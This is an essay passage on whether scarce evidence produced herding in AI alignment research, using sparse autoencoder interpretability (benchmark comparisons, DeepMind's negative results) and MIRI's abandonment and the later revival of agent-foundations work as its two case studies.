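Until early 2025, interpretability researchers judged one of their most popular methods, the sparse autoencoder, mainly by proxy measures. Several teams then compared it with much simpler tools, and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind soon made it a lower priority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gave up a program of mathematical research in 2024 without any comparable test. If scarce evidence prolongs herding, it should have affected how researchers joined and left these two lines of research.

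### How sparse autoencoders became popular

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. One number usually contributes to many unrelated ideas, so people can't read the list directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any given moment. Let x be the original list, f the features, and x̂ the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from f. Researchers trained early versions to minimize

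‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Another AI model then labels each feature based on passages that activate it. In one of Google's Gemma 2 models, for example, a feature responds to mentions of living rooms. Many researchers hoped that such features were the concepts the model itself used, so that a complete list might reveal a dangerous goal nobody had thought to look for.

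*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of research on sparse autoencoders to two 2023 papers, one by Bricken and colleagues and one by Cunningham and colleagues. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. Members of that team published an improved version in 2024. Their paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), described sparse autoencoders as an effective way to discover interpretable features.

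Shallow Review, a catalog of alignment research, lists 44 papers under sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. That is more than it lists for any other kind of interpretability research. It also lists an estimated 50 to 100 full-time researchers for sparse coding and describes the funders as "everyone, roughly".

The public evidence behind this growth was mostly indirect. Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not check whether an autoencoder had found them. Kantamneni and colleagues explain that most studies relied on proxies, such as how accurately the features rebuilt the original activations. They knew of three studies in which the features had helped with a practical task, including one on removing bias from a classifier. They also knew of two in which the features did worse than an alternative, including one on making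 a model forget knowledge useful for biological weapons.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on two tasks people wanted to use them for. The first was detecting whether a passage expressed a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second was steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers express the concept. The tests used 500 concepts for each of four locations inside two Gemma 2 models. An AI judge gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

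| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Retraining a small part of the model (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
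| Autoencoder feature chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Bad labels partly explain the weak detection result. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated feature labels, which often described particular words and missed broader ideas. When they used labeled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about as good as counting words. Steering did not improve, so bad labels are a less convincing explanation for the steering result, although a feature that detects a concept well may not be the best one for producing it.

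Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, and trained detectors called probes to answer it from a model's activations. They looked at four situations where they expected features to help most: when examples were scarce, one answer was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts.

To imitate a practitioner, the researchers chose the most promising of five ordinary methods for each dataset, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options led to better choices. With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe looked best on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly when these probes were among the options. With scarce or unbalanced data, they looked best on up to 40 datasets but still brought no average gain. A researcher who had studied only a few of those 40 could have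 written an encouraging paper in good faith. Autoencoder probes also did no better than a standard method when labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared during the project once a strong baseline was found, and that the project's lead researchers had "really wanted SAEs to win". Their final results were substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

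In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an attempt to find a practical use for autoencoders. They trained probes to recognize harmful intent in 4,046 requests, then tested them on 3,850 others that included unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training requests. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

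The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Seven of the report's eight authors had also worked on the optimistic 2024 paper. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, scientists never abandon the approach they trained in, but these researchers changed their minds within about a year and published evidence against their own earlier work. This makes the findings more credible than if a rival group had reported them.

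The three comparisons were not fully independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped write both the Kantamneni paper and the DeepMind report, and Wu and colleagues thank Nanda for suggestions on choosing features. All three relied heavily on the same collection of autoencoders, which DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. A flaw in that collection could have affected every result, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on a Llama model with different autoencoders.

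### What the defenders replied

Sam Marks, who led the planted-objective study described earlier, objected to the choice of task. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, because a probe needs only a direction that separates the examples. He therefore thought the negative results were evidence more about the usefulness of interpretability in general than about this method.

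Marks expected interpretability to be most valuable when people cannot collect examples that isolate the thinking they want to oversee. Linear probes need such examples, but it may be hard to build a dataset that separates a model saying what it believes from a model saying what it expects people to believe. Another participant in the exchange doubted that this problem would arise often if people put serious effort into creating data. Marks and his colleagues had used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender without examples that isolated gender, but he acknowledged that deleting gendered words turned out to work well too.

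Nanda replied that the harmful-intent test was only part of what had changed his mind. Several other practical attempts had failed, researchers had found many defects in the features, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He thought that if the method were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for it should not have been so hard. He also said his team disagreed about how much weight the test deserved.

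Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) worked around the lack of ground truth by testing autoencoders on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebutted AxBench. Using labeled examples to select and label features brought steering close to LoRA's result. But prompting had comfortably beaten LoRA in the original benchmark, so matching LoRA would not make autoencoders the best way to steer a model.

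Researchers still use and study sparse autoencoders in 2026, but expect less of them. Smith and colleagues found the features helpful for spotting accidental patterns in a dataset, such as differences in punctuation between harmful and harmless requests. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could often do this too. Several participants in the exchange with Marks thought the method was mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses to check by other means.

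None of these tests measured whether sparse autoencoders would make a powerful system safer. The models in the three 2025 comparisons had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models had at the time. Smith and colleagues assumed that if the method would eventually help with ambitious goals, it should already do something useful that other tools could not. That is reasonable, but neural networks would have failed such a test in the early 2000s. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

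### MIRI's retreat from agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealized agents. Researchers study, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or how it could trust a more capable successor that it builds. One result, logical induction, describes how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Mathematicians can check the proofs behind this result, but not whether the theory will help anyone align a real system.

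MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* dates the institute's focus on agent foundations to 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy projects that aimed to build AI on foundations other than today's machine learning. According to a 2019 MIRI fundraising appeal, donors had helped it double its alignment research team in two years.

MIRI dropped its 2017 projects first. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, saying they had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. He was not referring to agent foundations proper, which MIRI continued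 on a smaller scale.

MIRI kept most of its research from this period private by default. Outsiders knew that its leaders had started and then stopped the 2017 projects, and could read their reasons, but could see little of the research itself. Anyone who thought less of theoretical work because MIRI gave up on these projects was relying on its leaders' judgment, much as people in the standard cascade model rely on other people's earlier choices.

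The retreat from agent foundations came later, when MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research in its January 2024 update. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and some of its staff had become more pessimistic after seeing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a fall 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median expected time until artificial general intelligence was 9 years.

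MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of June. MIRI praised the team's work, but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about it yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

A shorter timeline can justify leaving a topic without any new evidence about its quality. Suppose a theory needs 20 more years of work, and artificial general intelligence has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The chance of finishing the theory in time is 63% if the median wait is 30 years, but 21% if it is 9 years, so the value of starting the work falls by two-thirds.

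Fast progress in AI therefore supported MIRI's decision, but only as evidence about how much time was left. Critics of the decision mostly disputed the other steps of the argument. MIRI staff member Lisa Thiergart recorded her dissent in the 2024 update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. A commenter on the update thought that only 10 to 20 people had tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared background assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether.

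If that description is right, the slow progress is only weak evidence that the problem is too hard. Suppose 15 researchers each make an attempt, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Their attempts then provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, by the formula for shared errors given earlier.

MIRI had much better feedback on its communication. Its leaders could see within days that the public responded to their warnings more reasonably than they had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and senators were soon discussing the risk of extinction. MIRI says this success increased its hope for a political solution. An organization that gets quick feedback on one kind of work and almost none on another may shift toward the first, even if both are equally valuable.

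### Researchers who carried on

Some of the people who left MIRI kept working on the topic. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding, but was getting back to his research. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organization, reported continuing work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right. Shallow Review lists 10 papers under agent foundations and has further small entries for closely related theories. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that the team was a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency.

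In 2026, Demski and two other former members of the MIRI team, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new agent-foundations group at Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. He agrees with MIRI that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. He still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at the knowledge alignment will need.

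Resolution drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the progress in AI that had discouraged MIRI. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that leading AI systems can now make nontrivial progress on theory, so a small group might accomplish much more in the time available. It also claims that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than trying to improve a metric. Resolution wrote in its launch post that a proof is worth a thousand experiments. Proofs give prompt and precise feedback about whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not about whether those assumptions will hold for a superintelligent system, something neither MIRI's critics nor its supporters could ever test.

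The new group is useful to the field even if its theory fails. In the models described earlier, an approach that everyone abandons produces no more evidence, so nobody finds out if leaving it was a mistake. Because a few people kept working on agent foundations, researchers could restart the program without first rediscovering what its members knew.

### Money, tools and good reasons

Money explains the return of agent foundations better than its decline. MIRI received about $6.4 million in the year it gave up on its 2017 projects. It described its funding situation as good (MIRI, 2020) and ran no winter fundraiser, so its leaders could afford to continue. In 2024 they controlled the budget, and the team lost its salaries because of their judgment. Resolution's grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and it plans to employ 40 to 80 people within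 two years of its launch. Theorists could hardly have gathered in one place so quickly without the grant. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Resolution's only funder for now, so the revival also depends heavily on one organization's opinion.

Funding for work on sparse autoencoders was plentiful throughout. That probably helped the topic grow, but it cannot explain why DeepMind's team turned away in 2025, since its employer was still paying for interpretability research. The company's commercial priorities did not obviously cause the change either. The team gave scientific reasons and moved to neighboring subjects, such as models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. A company can still steer a topic by employing many of the people who work on it, because in a field of 50 to 100 researchers, one team's change of plans has a noticeable effect.

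Free tools affected both the growth of sparse autoencoder research and the criticism of it. DeepMind's collection of trained autoencoders saved other researchers from training their own, and Wu and colleagues chose their models partly because autoencoders for them already existed. People may therefore have converged on the method because it was easy to start, without inferring anything from one another's choices. The same collection made large comparisons practical. Researchers were already using linear probes and prompting when sparse autoencoders became popular for language models, so they could have run small comparisons from the start, and feedback was scarce partly because few of them did.

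The proxies also made papers easy to write. A researcher could design a new autoencoder, show that it rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of features, and publish the improvement. Smith and colleagues urged people to do much less of this. Agent foundations has no comparable score, which may be one reason Shallow Review lists less than a quarter as many papers for it. But failures were not especially difficult to publish. The DeepMind team thought its results were unsuitable for a paper and posted them online, where the forum's editors promoted the post partly because it reported negative results.

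Many researchers may also have had good reasons to join. Smith and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders clearly found far more structure than chance would produce. They also wrote that the best justification for the community's large investment was the hope that the method could transform the rest of interpretability. A one-in-five chance of that could be worth a few years of many people's time. On this explanation, people sensibly joined because of the 2023 results, and some sensibly left because of the 2025 results. It fits the record at least as well as a cascade does.

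### What would identify a cascade

In a cascade, many of the people who join late should have private evidence against the approach. In the worked example, where private signals are correct 60% of the time, everybody joins once the cascade starts, whatever their own signal. The late joiners' signals are therefore a random sample, and 40% are unfavorable if the approach works and 60% if it does not. If people were following their own evidence, almost none of the joiners would have unfavorable signals.

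A small survey could detect a difference this large by asking 20 people who recently joined the topic whether their own evidence, apart from other people's choices, had favored it. If 40% of all recent joiners had unfavorable evidence, there is a 95% chance that at least five of the 20 would report it. If everyone had followed their own evidence but each person had a 10% chance of answering wrongly, the chance of five or more such reports would be 4%. The interviewer would have to ask people around the time they join, because those who later see a topic fail may remember doubts they never had.

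Private doubts alone would not be enough to show herding, since a salary or a small chance of a large success could also lead people to join a topic they doubt. Other observations would help distinguish these explanations.

| Observation | Copying others for information | Reading the same evidence | Following jobs and funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence of late joiners | often unfavorable | mostly favorable | often unfavorable |
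| Choices when people cannot see what others chose | spread out | barely change | barely change |
| Response to one credible negative result | many reconsider at once | depends on how strong the result is | small until the money moves |

A training program could create the conditions in the second row by showing a randomly chosen group of applicants how many others have picked each topic. It could also ask all applicants to rank the topics before and after reading the same summary of the evidence.

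The record on sparse autoencoders contains only hints of this kind. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had invested a lot of energy in a method without a ground truth, which made it "pretty unclear how well they work". But they wrote this after getting negative results, and did not say they had joined because others had. Marks mentioned that some of his thoughts were in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages", so at least one prominent researcher held relevant opinions that the field could not see. But those opinions were about which practical tests to run, and he was defending the method rather than following a crowd he distrusted.

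Marks also said he had not properly noticed that many people, perhaps most, were excited about sparse autoencoders because they hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking. He had long doubted that a complete account would be much more valuable than a vague one, and had wanted only an approximate tool. Researchers could therefore see one another working on the same topic without knowing that their reasons differed. If newcomers assumed that everyone working on the topic wanted a complete account, they overestimated the support for that goal. This is the clearest sign in either case that researchers' choice of topic hid their views, but nobody has shown that it changed anyone's decision.

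The response to the negative results is also ambiguous. Shallow Review still lists more papers on sparse coding than on any other kind of interpretability, at least eight months after DeepMind's report. The list must date from November 2025 or later, because it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted that month. A fragile cascade should have shrunk faster, but some of those papers must have been under way before the report appeared. Monthly counts of new projects would show how quickly people stopped joining.

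There is even less evidence of a cascade in agent foundations. Its researchers were too few to form a crowd, and MIRI's leaders were not following one when they left the topic. They wrote in 2020 that their next projects were unlikely to resemble the directions popular elsewhere. If there was a cascade, it was among people who never tried the topic because so few others had. Neither MIRI's statements nor the catalog of papers records what those people privately thought of it.
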